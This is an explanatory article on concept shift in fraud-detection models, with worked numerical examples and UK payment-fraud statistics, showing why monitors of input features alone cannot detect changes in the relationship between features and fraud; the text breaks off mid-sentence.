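# Concept shift in fraud detection and why monitoring the features can miss it

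## Fraud models and the ways their data can change

Banks, card issuers and online shops use statistical models to pick out the few fraudulent payments among many legitimate ones. A model learns from past payments how the details of a payment relate to whether it was fraudulent. This relationship can change after training, often because fraudsters change their methods, and the model then misclassifies payments it would once have classified correctly. Such a change is called concept shift, as distinct from a change in the mix of incoming payments.

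A company has the details of every payment at once but may not learn which payments were fraudulent until weeks later, so a check that runs immediately can use only the details. Concept shift can leave the overall distribution of those details unchanged, in which case the check will detect nothing, even if the model has begun to miss most of the fraud.

### From payment to decision

A model's inputs are called its features, or X. *Credit Card Fraud Detection*, by Dal Pozzolo, Boracchi and colleagues, describes a system modelled on the one their industrial partner runs. A payment request carries only a few raw variables, such as merchant, cardholder, amount, date and time. The system then adds features computed from the customer's history, such as average spending per week or month, the number of payments in a day and the location of the last purchase. These features let the model pick out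 a payment that looks ordinary by itself but is odd for this customer.

The label, Y, is 1 for a fraudulent payment and 0 for a legitimate one. The model learns from past payments with known labels to estimate P(Y=1|X), the probability of fraud given the features. That estimate is the payment's score.

The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2018/389* (2018) allows a provider to let a customer make an online payment without the usual two proofs of identity if it rates the payment as low-risk. The provider must combine the customer's spending pattern, payment history and other factors into one risk score for each payment. It must also have found nothing unusual about the payer's device or location, and both the payment amount and the provider's fraud rate must stay under fixed limits.

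*Machine Learning for Fraud Detection in E-Commerce* (2021), by Tax, de Vries and colleagues at the travel site Booking.com, describes a separate decision system that combines model scores with rules written by investigators. For each request, the system can do nothing, ask for additional verification, block the request or send the case to an investigator. It can err by blocking or annoying a genuine customer or wasting an investigator's time, or by letting fraud through.

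If the company can put a price on both mistakes, the threshold follows from them. Let a false alarm cost a and a missed fraud cost m, and let p be the probability that a payment is fraudulent. Flagging the payment has an expected cost of (1 − p)a, and letting it through has an expected cost of pm. Flagging is therefore cheaper whenever

p > a / (a + m).

If a missed fraud costs a company 99 times as much as a false alarm, the company should flag every payment with a fraud probability above 1%. This only works if the model's scores are calibrated, meaning that about 3% of the payments with a score of 3% are fraudulent, for example. Tax and colleagues point out that calibration is hard to maintain in fraud detection because fraudsters adapt and the fraud rate sometimes changes quickly.

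Many systems set the alert threshold by staff capacity instead of prices. Dal Pozzolo and colleagues treat a day's alerts as the k payments with the highest scores, where k is the number that investigators can check, and *Streaming Active Learning Strategies for Real-Life Credit Card Fraud Detection* (2018) uses the same set-up. The threshold then changes with the day's scores, but the number of alerts stays at k however much fraud there is.

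### Recall and precision

A hypothetical company handles 1,000,000 payments a month, of which 2,000 are fraudulent. The fraud rate, π, is 0.2%, about the rate that Dal Pozzolo and colleagues found in two large sets of European online card payments. The company's model has a single feature, whether the customer has used the device before. Fraud accounts for 1,800 of the 50,000 payments from new devices and 200 of the 950,000 payments from known devices.

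The probability of fraud is then 1,800/50,000 = 3.6% for a new device and 200/950,000 = 0.021% for a known one. With the threshold at 1%, the model flags every payment from a new device and lets all the others through.

Recall is the share of fraudulent payments that the model flags. Here it is 1,800 out of 2,000, or 90%. Precision is the share of flagged payments that are fraudulent. Here it is 1,800 out of 50,000, or 3.6%. The share of all payments classified correctly would be a poor guide, since a model that flagged nothing would get 99.8% of them right.

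A precision of 3.6% means 48,200 false alarms a month. The company may accept that if each flag only prompts the customer for a code from a phone, but it can't if an investigator has to call each cardholder. Dal Pozzolo and colleagues warn that investigators who see too many false alarms might ignore further alerts, so they judge a model mainly by its precision among the alerts that staff can check. Precision is also easier to measure than recall, because a company can compute it from the labels of flagged payments alone, while recall depends on how many frauds are among the payments that nobody checked.

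### The joint distribution, written two ways

All of these percentages come from one object, the joint distribution P(X,Y), which gives the share of payments for every combination of features and label. It splits into two factors in two different ways:

P(X,Y) = P(X) P(Y|X) = P(Y) P(X|Y).

The joint distribution of features and labels, P(X, Y), can be split in two ways. The first, P(X)P(Y|X), starts with the distribution of the features over all payments, P(X), and multiplies it by P(Y|X), the relationship that the model tries to learn. The second, P(Y)P(X|Y), starts with the fraud rate and then describes how the features are distributed within each class. For example, if 5% of payments come from new devices and 3.6% of those are fraudulent, then fraudulent payments from new devices make up 0.18% of all payments. The second split gives the same figure, since 0.2% of payments are fraudulent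 and 90% of those come from new devices.

The second split also shows what P(X) consists of. Write p₀ for the feature distribution of legitimate payments and p₁ for that of fraudulent ones. The distribution over all payments is a mixture of the two, weighted by the fraud rate:

p(x) = (1 − π) p₀(x) + π p₁(x).

Legitimate customers use a new device in 48,200 of 998,000 payments, or 4.83%, and fraudsters in 90%. The mixture is 0.998 × 4.83% + 0.002 × 90% = 5%, as it should be. Bayes' rule then gives the probability of fraud for any set of features:

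P(Y=1|x) = π p₁(x) / p(x).

For a new device, that is 0.002 × 0.9 / 0.05 = 3.6%. *A Survey on Concept Drift Adaptation* (Gama, Žliobaitė and colleagues, 2013), a standard reference on changing data, starts from the same two formulas, written for any number of classes.

Recall is the share of p₁ that falls in the flagged region, so it depends only on how fraudulent payments look. Precision is the average of P(Y=1|x) over the flagged payments, so it also depends on how legitimate customers behave and on the fraud rate.

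### Covariate shift, concept shift and label shift

Each kind of shift is a statement about which factor changes between training and use.

- Covariate shift: P(X) changes and P(Y|X) does not.
- Concept shift: P(Y|X) changes, whether or not P(X) does. If P(X) stays exactly the same, the shift is pure concept shift.
- Label shift: P(Y) changes and P(X|Y) does not.

The first two definitions use the split by features and the third uses the split by label, so the third can overlap with the first two. Suppose fraud doubles to 4,000 of the same million monthly payments, while fraudulent and legitimate payments each look as they did before. This is label shift. New devices now account for 3,600 frauds and about 48,100 legitimate payments, so the probability of fraud on a new device rises from 3.6% to about 7%. P(Y|X) has changed, so this is also concept shift by the second definition. It is mild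 because label shift multiplies the odds of fraud by the same factor for every payment (here about two), which keeps the payments in the same order of risk. A model that flags new devices still has a recall of 90%, and its precision rises.

Moreno-Torres, Raeder and colleagues (2012) tried to settle such definitions for the whole field in *A unifying view on dataset shift in classification*, and theirs are stricter. Their definitions depend on the direction of causation. In some problems the features determine the label, as in card fraud, their example, where the user's behaviour determines whether there is fraud. In others the label determines the features, as a disease determines its symptoms. They allow covariate shift only in the first type of problem and label shift, which they call prior probability shift, only in the second. Their concept shift requires P(X) to stay the same where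 features cause labels, and P(Y) to stay the same where labels cause features.

The causal condition is hard to apply to fraud. One could just as well argue that a thief pays from a new device because the card is stolen, which makes the label the cause. In *Characterizing Concept Drift*, Webb, Hyde and colleagues (2015) object to the condition because many real problems probably mix causal directions and many learning methods use only the correlation between features and label. They drop the condition and reserve the word "pure" for cases in which the other factor does not change. The definitions above also omit the causal condition, and the one for concept shift uses "pure" in the same way. Covariate shift as defined above matches Webb and colleagues' "pure covariate drift"; they use "covariate drift" for any change in P(X).

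The 2012 scheme has a second difficulty, which is its residual category for shifts in which both P(X) and P(Y|X) change. Moreno-Torres and colleagues, who consider such shifts "impossible to solve", write that researchers usually leave them aside because they are rarer and because they are so hard. Yet in their conclusion they write that adversaries in fraud detection and other fields tend to produce this general kind of shift. Since real changes in fraud will often move P(X) somewhat, pure concept shift is best understood as the limiting case, in which monitoring P(X) does not help detect the change at all.

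Concept shift can affect only some payments. Webb and colleagues describe a new form of fraud that changes the probability of fraud only in the contexts where it occurs, while older forms continue unchanged. They call this subconcept drift.

### What "concept drift" means to different authors

Most of this literature says "drift" where the definitions above say "shift", and it uses "concept drift" in at least two senses.

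In the broad sense, concept drift is any change in the joint distribution, so covariate shift is a form of it. Gama and colleagues and Webb and colleagues define it this way, and *Learner-based Concept Drift Detection* (2026) still uses this definition. In *Learning under Concept Drift* (2020), Lu, Liu and colleagues considered the narrower 2012 scheme but decided against it, partly because changes in P(Y|X) usually come with other changes and partly because a growing number of publications already used the broad meaning.

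In the narrow sense, concept drift is a change in P(Y|X) only. *Frouros* (2022), which presents a software library for detecting drift, uses the term this way and calls a change in P(X) "data drift". So does *Adaptive Fraud Detection System Using Dynamic Risk Features* (2018). When P(Y|X) changes, a fraud model that nobody updates keeps predicting the old probability of fraud for a payment whose probability is now different.

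Authors who use the broad sense usually call the narrow one "real concept drift". Its counterpart is "virtual drift", for which Gama and colleagues list several incompatible meanings, including a change in the data that leaves the target concept the same and a change that moves the decision boundary. They also describe real drift as not visible from the distribution of the inputs, although by their own definition it can occur with or without a change in P(X). Their description is strictly true only when P(X) stays the same.

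The distinction matters because a detector of "concept drift" in the broad sense may monitor only the features. For example, *Dataset shift quantification for credit card fraud detection* (2019) aims to detect concept drift early in Belgian card payments, adds that it more precisely means dataset shift (Moreno-Torres and colleagues' name for any change in the joint distribution), and then measures covariate shift. A reader who took "concept drift" in its narrow sense would expect protection against a different problem.

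### Two changes worked through

The device example shows how differently the two main kinds of shift affect the same model. In both cases below, the model still flags every payment from a new device.

| | At the start | Covariate shift | Pure concept shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| New-device payments | 50,000 | 100,000 | 50,000 |
| Frauds among them | 1,800 | 3,600 | 200 |
| Known-device payments | 950,000 | 900,000 | 950,000 |
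| Frauds among them | 200 | about 189 | 1,800 |
| Fraud probability, new device | 3.6% | 3.6% | 0.4% |
| Fraud probability, known device | 0.021% | 0.021% | 0.19% |
| Recall | 90% | 95% | 10% |
| Precision | 3.6% | 3.6% | 0.4% |

Under covariate shift, payments from new devices double to 100,000, while the probability of fraud within each group stays the same. The share of payments from new devices rises from 5% to 10%, which any reasonable check on the features would detect. Recall still improves to 95%, because a larger share of all fraud is now in the group that the model flags. The company has twice as many alerts and nearly twice as much fraud to deal with, but the model's probabilities are as accurate as before. A more realistic model could do worse, because it may have learned some rare types of payment badly, and those types may become common. Webb and colleagues credit a version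 of this point to the computer scientist Alexey Tsymbal.

Much here depends on the assumption that fraud rates stay the same. If the extra 50,000 payments come from honest customers who have just bought new phones, there is no reason to expect fraud on new devices to double too. If it stays at 1,800 cases, the probability of fraud on a new device falls to 1.8%, recall stays at 90% and precision halves. The fall in probability is concept shift by definition, even though no fraudster has done anything differently. Strict covariate shift requires fraud to grow in proportion to payments from new devices, which seems rather unusual.

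Under pure concept shift, the two groups stay the same size but their fraud counts swap, leaving 200 frauds on new devices and 1,800 on known ones. Recall falls from 90% to 10%. The company still sees 50,000 new-device payments and 950,000 known-device payments, its model still raises 50,000 alerts, and the fraud rate is still 0.2%. For the group sizes to match exactly, 1,600 legitimate payments have to move from known to new devices as 1,600 frauds move the other way. This exact match is an idealisation that isolates the change in P(Y|X).

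New devices are still the riskier group after the change, at 0.4% against 0.19%, so the model still ranks the two groups correctly, but most of the difference between them has gone. Retraining on the new labels would correct the probabilities, but it would not restore recall if the device were still the only feature. Neither group would reach the 1% threshold, so the retrained model would flag nothing.

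## How the link between features and fraud changes

A thief with stolen card details decides what to buy, how much to spend and which device to use. The payment is fraudulent before it has an amount or a device, so these features depend on the label. When fraudsters change their methods, p₁, the feature distribution of fraudulent payments, changes first, and P(Y|X) changes as a result.

### Why covariate shift is a poor default

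In *Adversarial Classification* (2004), Dalvi, Domingos and colleagues model detection as a game between a classifier and an adversary. Legitimate and malicious cases come from separate distributions, and the adversary can alter only the malicious ones. Each alteration has a cost, and the adversary makes it only if fooling the classifier is worth more. Fraud detection is one of their motivating cases, although they ran their experiments on spam. They assume that each side knows the other's costs and that the adversary knows the classifier, which they admit is unlikely in practice. The argument here relies only on their simplest rule, that fraudsters alter only their own payments.

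Under that rule p₁ changes while p₀ and π stay the same. The odds of fraud for a payment with features x are the fraudulent share of payments at x divided by the legitimate share:

odds(x) = π p₁(x) / ((1 − π) p₀(x)).

If p₁ changes to p₁′, the odds that a payment with features x is fraudulent are multiplied by p₁′(x)/p₁(x). P(Y|X) therefore changes for every kind of payment that fraudsters now make more or less often, unless legitimate customers never make that kind of payment, in which case the probability of fraud stays at 1. P(X) also changes, by π(p₁′ − p₁), but this change is small because π is small.

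Under covariate shift, P(X) changes but the odds of fraud at each x stay the same. For this to happen, at each x, the number of fraudulent payments has to grow or shrink by the same factor as the number of legitimate ones. Customers and thieves make their decisions separately, so there is little reason to expect the two factors to match.

Schölkopf, Janzing and colleagues (2012), in *On Causal and Anticausal Learning*, approach the same question through causation. Suppose a cause C produces an effect E through a mechanism, P(E|C). They assume that the mechanism and the distribution of the cause carry no information about each other, so a change in one gives no reason to expect a change in the other. If the features X cause the label Y, the mechanism is P(Y|X), which should stay the same when P(X) changes, so covariate shift is a natural assumption. If the label causes the features, the mechanism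 is P(X|Y). P(Y|X) then follows from P(X|Y) and P(Y) by Bayes' rule, and usually changes when either of them does. In their example of this second case, a person's intention to write a 7 produces the handwritten image that a model has to read.

According to *Binary Quantification and Dataset Shift* (2023), it is convenient to split the joint distribution into P(X)P(Y|X) when features cause labels, and into P(Y)P(X|Y) when labels cause features. The textbook *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021) adds that label shift is a reasonable assumption when the label is the cause. In fraud the label is the cause, but the assumption fails because fraudsters change p₁ once a model starts to catch them. A disease, by contrast, keeps the same symptoms after doctors learn to recognise it. Dalvi and colleagues make a related criticism of methods for handling concept drift, which let the data change over time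 but not in response to the classifier.

*Managing dataset shift by adversarial validation for credit scoring* (2021) assumes the opposite causal direction, treating a borrower's behaviour as the cause of a good or bad outcome, much as Moreno-Torres and colleagues treated card fraud. This is plausible for loans, because the income and debts on an application exist before any default. Some payment features also come before the fraud, such as a customer's past spending, which may affect who becomes a victim. But someone already committing fraud chooses the amount, device and time of a payment, and can choose differently tomorrow. The causal direction in fraud therefore probably varies by feature. The case against covariate shift holds either way, because the odds formula doesn't depend on the causal direction.

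### Fraud that resembles ordinary payments

p₁ changes most directly when fraud starts to look more like ordinary payments. In the device example, suppose 1,600 of the 1,800 monthly frauds on new devices start to look like payments from known devices, while legitimate customers behave as before. Payments from new devices fall from 50,000 to 48,400 (5% to 4.84% of the total). The probability of fraud falls from 3.6% to 0.41% on a new device and rises from 0.021% to 0.19% on a known one. Recall falls from 90% to 10%. The damage is almost the same as under pure concept shift, but P(X) moves slightly because no legitimate payments shifted to new devices to replace the frauds that left.

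Solozobov (2026), in *Evidence Sufficiency Under Delayed Ground Truth*, writes that when fraudsters change their patterns to evade detection, the distribution of the features, P(X), stays the same. This is strictly true only if legitimate payments happen to change in a way that offsets the change in fraud. It is a fair approximation when fraud is rare, but Solozobov asserts it without measuring it on real fraudsters.

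British figures show that the make-up of fraud changes. UK Finance's *Annual Fraud Report 2026* (2026), from the trade body for British banks, puts the average loss from a stolen card used remotely at £132 in 2025, down from £300 in 2016, while the number of cases rose from 1.4 million to 3.2 million. UK Finance credits stronger authentication for the smaller losses. Small frauds may also be harder to detect, but these figures aren't enough to show that, because they cover only successful frauds and leave out legitimate spending. The trend isn't steady either. According to The Paypers' *UK Finance* (2026), cases fell by 19% and losses by only 10% in the first half of 2026 compared with a year earlier, so the average loss rose by about 11%.

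Resemblance has a price for the fraudster. Dalvi and colleagues observe that a spammer will not alter a message so far that it no longer sells anything, and a thief likewise has to end up with money or goods. Still, the limiting case is useful. If fraudulent payments have exactly the same feature distribution as legitimate ones, p₁ = p₀, then the mixture of the two is also p₀, and Bayes' rule gives

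P(Y=1|x) = π p₀(x) / p₀(x) = π

for every x. The features now carry no information about fraud. Any rule for flagging payments catches the same share of frauds as it flags of legitimate payments, so drawing lots would do as well. If fraudsters used new devices exactly as often as customers do, flagging every new device would catch 4.83% of fraud, or about 97 cases a month, with a precision of 0.2%. Retraining would not help, and neither would a more sophisticated model with the same features.

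Short of that limit, the degree of resemblance still restricts how well any model can separate fraud from legitimate payments. A model's recall can exceed the share of legitimate payments it flags by at most the total variation distance between p₁ and p₀, which is the largest difference between the probabilities the two distributions assign to the same set of payments. In the device example, this distance falls from about 85 percentage points (90% − 4.83%) to about 5 after the change. With several features, the distance depends on how they occur together. Fraudsters who match customers on amounts and on devices separately can still stand out if they combine the two in ways that customers rarely do.

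### Fraud with a cause outside the recorded features

In authorised push payment (APP) fraud, a criminal tricks the account holder into sending the money, whereas in unauthorised fraud someone else makes the payment without the account holder's permission. Because the customer makes the APP payment, the criminal doesn't need to imitate them, and the device, location and login may all be the customer's usual ones. The deception that makes the payment fraudulent happens elsewhere, perhaps in a phone call or over months of messages.

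APP fraud cost British victims £576.4 million in 2025, 19% more than in 2024, while unauthorised losses fell 5% to £703.4 million. According to LBC's *Jump in APP scam losses* (2026), APP losses in the first half of 2026 rose 22% from a year earlier to £316 million, over 138,345 cases, while unauthorised losses fell 2% to £343.5 million. APP fraud therefore made up 48% of all payment fraud losses in that period, up from 35% in 2020, but only about 8% of cases.

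The Paypers reports that UK Finance attributes the change to better authentication and detection, which have made traditional fraud harder and pushed criminals towards scams in which the victim pays. That would be an adversary responding to the classifier, as Dalvi and colleagues describe. The explanation is plausible, but national totals cannot show why criminals switched. UK Finance also represents the banks and is campaigning for technology and telecoms firms to bear more of the cost, so it has an interest in stressing how well the banks' defences work.

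UK Finance distinguishes two forms of APP fraud. In malicious redirection, the victim means to pay a genuine payee, such as the solicitor handling a house purchase, but a criminal supplies different account details. In malicious payee fraud, the victim pays the intended payee, who never provides the goods or investment. Redirection has fallen from over half of APP losses in 2020 to just under a quarter, while losses to malicious payees rose by 35% in 2025 to £437 million. A bank can check whether the name on the receiving account matches the intended payee, which helps against redirection but not against a dishonest seller who gives the right name. Investment scams also often begin with small payments that, in UK Finance's words, "may not appear unusual", and that may differ from genuine investments only in what the payee intends to do with the money.

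A short formula shows how this changes P(Y|X). Let U stand for something the company does not record, such as whether someone has deceived the customer. Then

P(Y=1|x) = Σᵤ P(Y=1|x,u) P(u|x).

If deception becomes more common among payments with features x, P(Y=1|x) rises even when the probability of fraud given both x and u stays constant. Covariate shift in the full set of features can therefore be concept shift in the recorded ones. *Class Prior Estimation under Covariate Shift* (2022) points out that label shift, by contrast, still holds when information is lost from the features, because if the distribution of all the features within each class stays the same, so does the distribution of any subset of them.

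A scam's effect on P(X) depends on whether it adds a payment or replaces one. An investment scam may lead to payments that the victim would not otherwise have made, and these shift P(X) slightly. A redirected house deposit replaces a payment the customer was already going to make, for the same amount and from the same device. If the model has no information about the payee's account, the fraudulent payment has the same features as the legitimate one it replaced, so P(X) does not change.

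### Changes among legitimate customers

P(Y|X) can also change when fraudsters do nothing new. The survey *Credit card fraud detection using machine learning* (2020) suggests seasonal changes in customers' buying habits, with fraud strategies staying the same, as an example of covariate shift, but this is generally concept shift. If only p₀ changes, to p₀′, the odds of fraud at x change by the factor p₀(x)/p₀′(x). Fraud becomes less likely among the kinds of payment that customers now make more often, and more likely among those they make less often.

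In the device example, honest customers with new phones had a mild effect, but a larger increase in their payments could push the probability of fraud on new devices below the 1% threshold. This would happen if new devices still accounted for 1,800 frauds a month but more than 180,000 payments. A model with up-to-date probabilities would then stop flagging payments from new devices and miss all 1,800 frauds. The old model would keep its recall of 90%, but more than 99% of its alerts would be false. A feature monitor should easily detect a change this large, because legitimate customers make 99.8% of payments, so P(X) moves almost as far as p₀ does.

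Fraud on a channel often grows with the number of customers using it, which is the best argument for covariate shift as an approximation. UK Finance recorded just over 25,000 cases of mobile banking fraud in 2025, 21% more than in 2024, and says the increase tracks growth in registrations and use. The number of regular users had grown by more than a quarter in 2024. If fraudulent and legitimate use of a channel grow at similar rates, the odds of fraud on that channel stay roughly constant. But covariate shift requires the odds to stay constant for every combination of features within the channel. Mobile banking losses fell by 10% even as cases rose, which UK Finance attributes partly to customers making smaller transfers and partly to better security. If customers and thieves both moved to smaller transfers at the same rate, P(Y|X) could stay the same, but security that stops only some kinds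 of fraud would change it.

### Changes in what counts as fraud

Sometimes the labels change while the payments stay the same. On 7 October 2024, the United Kingdom's Payment Systems Regulator (PSR) introduced a rule that made reimbursement for APP fraud mandatory for the payments it covers and split the liability between the sending and receiving firms. Reimbursement had previously followed a voluntary code (Regulation Tomorrow, 2026). The PSR first announced a maximum of £415,000 per claim (PSR, 2023) but later set it at £85,000 (PSR, 2024). The rule excludes international transfers and transfers within the same bank (Which?, 2026).

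A rule that makes banks refund scam victims can change a model's labels if the company takes them from reimbursed claims. Payments that were labelled legitimate because the bank refused to refund them now count as fraud. Suppose this applies to 1,000 payments a month from known devices. Fraud on known devices rises from 200 cases to 1,200, and its probability from 0.021% to 0.13%. The overall fraud rate rises from 0.2% to 0.3%, and the model's recall falls from 90% to 60%. P(X) stays the same because the payments themselves haven't changed. Over time, the rule may also change how banks and victims behave, which can change P(X) too. If investigators instead label a payment by whether someone deceived the customer, regardless of who bears the loss, the rule itself changes no labels.

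Labels based on reimbursement can also leave out a lot of fraud. UK Finance (2026) reported that banks reimbursed 61% of APP losses in 2025. The regulator's figure for the first 15 months of the rule was 89%, but it counts only payments the rule covers.

Whether fraud appears to rise or fall can depend on how an organisation dates each case. The consultancy Frontier Economics, which evaluated the new rule for the regulator, dated each scam by when it took place. The regulator's managing director cited that evaluation when saying that losses were down. UK Finance, which reported the 19% rise in 2025, dates each case by when the bank closes the claim. LBC's *APP fraud losses have fallen by an estimated £73m per year* (2026) explains this difference, but the £73 million in its headline is Frontier Economics' estimate of the annual net benefit to consumers, which includes better reimbursement.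 The choice of date matters most for slow scams. Victims of romance fraud can make around ten payments before they realise what has happened, according to UK Finance, and until then a bank has no reason to label any of the payments as fraud.

### When the feature distribution stays exactly the same

Let π′, p₀′ and p₁′ be the values after a change. P(X) stays exactly the same if, and only if, at every x

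π′p₁′(x) − πp₁(x) = (1 − π)p₀(x) − (1 − π′)p₀′(x).

The left side is the increase in the share of all payments that are fraudulent and have features x, and the right side is the decrease in the share that are legitimate and have features x. Each extra fraudulent payment must come with one fewer legitimate payment with the same features.

Relabelling always meets this condition, because a payment that leaves one class joins the other. A redirected payment also meets it if the payee's account is not a feature. In other cases, independent changes by fraudsters and customers have to cancel at every x, as they did when 1,600 frauds and 1,600 legitimate payments swapped devices. That would be a coincidence. Fraudsters cannot produce pure concept shift by changing only their own features, because with p₀ and π fixed, the equation reduces to p₁′ = p₁, so the distribution of features among frauds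 must stay the same.

Whether a change meets the condition also depends on which features the company records. In the device example, the pure concept shift makes 1,600 more of the 950,000 payments from known devices fraudulent, while the total stays the same. Suppose the extra frauds are phone scams in which the victim pays while on a call, and that 1% of all other payments, fraudulent or legitimate, are also made during a call. A company that records only the device sees no change. If it also records calls, it sees known-device payments made during a call rise by 17%, from 9,500 to 11,084 a month.

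The extra feature also restores most of the model's ability to detect fraud. Of those 11,084 payments, 1,602 (about 14%) are fraudulent, far above the 1% threshold, so a model retrained on both features would flag them and reach a recall of 80%. A model retrained on the device alone would flag nothing. Banks are already looking beyond their own records for such information. UK Finance describes Scams Signal, a scheme that passes real-time signals from mobile networks to banks.

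Adding a feature cannot hide an existing change in P(X), because if the joint distribution of device and call stays fixed, so does the distribution of device. But how much a new feature helps depends on the type of fraud. Knowing that a customer has never paid an account before would help to expose a redirected payment to a regular supplier. It would help much less against a fake online shop, because customers often pay genuine shops for the first time too. A feature may also lose its value once the company starts to use it. In Dalvi and colleagues' model, the adversary has no reason to disguise a feature until the classifier measures it.

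## Why a monitor of features cannot see the change

The most direct way to detect a change in P(Y|X) is to compare the model's scores with new labels. But labels take time and money, and *Flexible and Efficient* (2025) points out that constant checking wastes them when the model turns out to be stable. Companies therefore often monitor the features and scores instead.

### What the usual monitors compute

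A feature monitor compares recent payments with a reference set, often the model's training data. It expresses the difference as a number and raises an alarm when that number passes a threshold.

The population stability index (PSI) sorts the values of a feature into bins and compares the share of payments in each bin:

PSI = Σ (new share − old share) × ln(new share / old share).

PSI is zero when all the shares match. Solozobov calls it the most common monitoring metric in financial services and notes that the usual alarm threshold of 0.2 has no theoretical basis. In the device example of covariate shift, the share of payments from new devices doubles from 5% to 10%, yet the PSI is only 0.037, so a company that relied on the usual threshold would get no alarm.

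The Kolmogorov–Smirnov (KS) test suits numerical features such as the amount. It compares the share of old payments at or below each amount with the share of new ones, and its statistic is the largest gap between the two shares. For the device feature, the gap is 5 percentage points. With a million payments in each month, chance rarely produces a gap above about 0.2 points, so the test would easily detect the doubling.

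Maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) compares old and new payments on all the features together. It uses a kernel, a function that measures how similar two payments are. The squared MMD is the average similarity between pairs of old payments, plus the average between pairs of new ones, minus twice the average between an old payment and a new one. With a suitable kernel, MMD is zero only if the two distributions are identical, so it can detect a change in how features occur together even when each feature's own distribution stays the same.

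Another approach is to train a second classifier to predict which period a payment comes from, without using fraud labels. If the two periods have the same feature distribution and contribute equal numbers of payments, the classifier can do no better than 50% accuracy on payments it has not been trained on. In the covariate shift, its best strategy is to assign payments from new devices to the later month and those from known devices to the earlier one, which is right 52.5% of the time.

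The remaining monitors use the fraud model's output. A company can apply PSI or the KS test to the scores, or it can track how certain the model is. For a score s, the confidence is the larger of s and 1 − s, and the entropy is

−s log₂ s − (1 − s) log₂(1 − s),

which is highest at a score of 50% and zero at 0% or 100%. The hope is that a model becomes less certain when it receives unfamiliar payments.

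These are the values that each monitor would give for the device example, leaving out sampling noise:

| | No change | Covariate shift | Pure concept shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| PSI, device or score | 0 | 0.037 | 0 |
| KS gap | 0 | 5 points | 0 |
| MMD squared (similarity 1 for the same kind of device, otherwise 0) | 0 | 0.005 | 0 |
| Accuracy of the old-or-new classifier | 50% | 52.5% | 50% |
| Average entropy, in bits | 0.014 | 0.025 | 0.014 |
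| Average confidence | 99.80% | 99.62% | 99.80% |
| Actual recall | 90% | 95% | 10% |

Every monitor responds to the covariate shift, which improved recall, but none responds to the pure concept shift, after which the model misses 90% of fraud.

### Why the alarm rate stays the same

The zeros in the table are not specific to these monitors or to a model with one feature. Write X₁, …, Xₙ for the features of the payments in a period, f for the fraud model and R for the reference data. Some monitors also use random numbers U, for example to choose the payments that train the old-or-new classifier. Every monitor described above then has the form

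T = g(X₁, …, Xₙ; f, R, U).

The labels of the new payments appear nowhere in this formula. Suppose P(Y|X) changes while the features X₁, …, Xₙ keep the same joint distribution. T is then the same function of inputs with the same distribution, so T keeps its distribution too. For any threshold c,

P(T > c after the change) = P(T > c before the change).

The right side is the monitor's false-alarm rate. A monitor that raises a false alarm in 1% of months will therefore raise an alarm in 1% of months after the change, however much fraud the model now misses. Lowering the threshold until it raises an alarm in 10% of months also raises the false-alarm rate to 10%. Using more payments or a more elaborate g does not help. Combining several monitors does not help either, because the combination is still a function of the features. If a monitor runs every day, the whole sequence of daily results has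 the same distribution as before, so the next alarm typically takes as long to come as it would have without the change.

If payments are independent, a monitor of the features cannot detect the change as long as P(X) stays the same for a single payment. If they are not independent, the joint distribution of the features across payments must also stay the same. For example, suppose thieves start to send their payments in quick bursts without altering the month's overall mix of amounts and devices. P(X) stays the same but the joint distribution changes, so a monitor that uses the order of the payments could detect the bursts.

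The proof also requires f to stay fixed, and some methods that seem to escape the proof meet this condition. Solozobov rates disagreement between several models as a moderately good indicator of changes in P(Y|X), on the grounds that different architectures may respond differently to such a change. But the predictions of fixed models depend only on the features, so whether two of them disagree is also a function of X, and the rate of disagreement stays the same under pure concept shift. A monitor by Cerqueira and colleagues, described in Gomes (2021), *Learning for Delayed Partially Labelled Data Streams*, has the same limitation. It trains a "student" model to imitate the predictions of a "teacher" model and treats a rise in imitation errors as a sign of concept drift. This comparison uses no new labels, so the error rate can't change unless the features do.

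Disagreement between models can reveal pure concept shift if a company retrains one of them on recent labels, but then the information comes from the labels. Similarly, customer complaints are not a function of X and help because they are partial, delayed labels.

### What Žliobaitė's paper established

Authors who mention this limit usually cite Žliobaitė's *Change with Delayed Labeling* (2010). Solozobov cites it, and so does *Challenges in Benchmarking Stream Learning Algorithms with Real-world Data* (2020), which says that a shift of this kind is impossible to detect without labels and disputes the idea that it is easy to handle.

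The 2010 paper addresses the wider question in its subtitle, "When is it Detectable?" According to Krempl and Spiliopoulou (2013), in *Learning from Evolving Feature and Label Streams*, it studies when unlabelled data are enough, and detection is possible if the change in P(X) is related to the change in P(Y|X). Gomes also describes the paper as an analysis of the conditions for detection. If the two changes are unrelated, detection from unlabelled data is impossible, and the short proof above shows this without relying on the 2010 paper.

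The condition is hard to use because unlabelled data cannot show whether it holds. They can show that P(X) has changed, but linking that change to P(Y|X) requires labels or outside knowledge. Krempl and Spiliopoulou list two resulting errors: a false alarm when only P(X) changes, and a missed change when only P(Y|X) changes.

They suggest using past labelled data to learn how the two have changed together, then updating the model from new features alone, which they call drift mining. This might work for a pattern that repeats every December. It's less promising against fraudsters, who have no reason to keep to the old relationship when they invent a new method.

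### Why any estimate of recall can be wrong by 40 points

A company might want an estimate of recall instead of an alarm. Next month could go one of two ways. In version A, nothing changes and the model's recall is 90%. In version B, the pure concept shift occurs and its recall is 10%. The company's past labels and the distribution of the new features are the same in both versions.

Suppose the company computes an estimate r, in percent, from its past labels and the new features. Whatever r is,

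|r − 90| + |r − 10| ≥ 80,

so the estimate is wrong by at least 40 points in one of the two versions. The estimation method cannot adapt its answer to the true version, because every possible set of features is equally likely in both. The same inequality holds on average for methods that involve random sampling.

An estimate of 50% would be wrong by 40 points in both versions. An estimate of 90% would be right in version A and wrong by 80 points in version B. Methods that estimate accuracy from the model's own scores give the 90% estimate in both versions, because the scores have the same distribution in both. Precision is 3.6% in version A and 0.4% in version B, so any single estimate of it must be wrong by at least 1.6 points in at least one version.

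More extreme cases than versions A and B are possible. Either group of devices is large enough to contain all 2,000 frauds, so P(X) and the fraud rate are compatible with any recall from 0% to 100%. Any estimate of recall based on them could therefore be wrong by at least 50 percentage points. Collecting more unlabelled payments doesn't narrow the range. To narrow it, the company needs either labels or an assumption that limits how P(Y|X) can change.

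### Two experiments with altered labels

Solozobov tested feature monitors in two preprints from April 2026. The earlier experiment, in the preprint on delayed ground truth, used IEEE-CIS, a public dataset of 590,540 real online payments made over 182 days. Of these payments, 3.5% were fraudulent. Solozobov trained a simple logistic regression model on the first 30 days and followed it through five more 30-day periods. The monitors tracked 52 features, as well as the model's scores and its uncertainty.

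Solozobov then altered the data in three ways:

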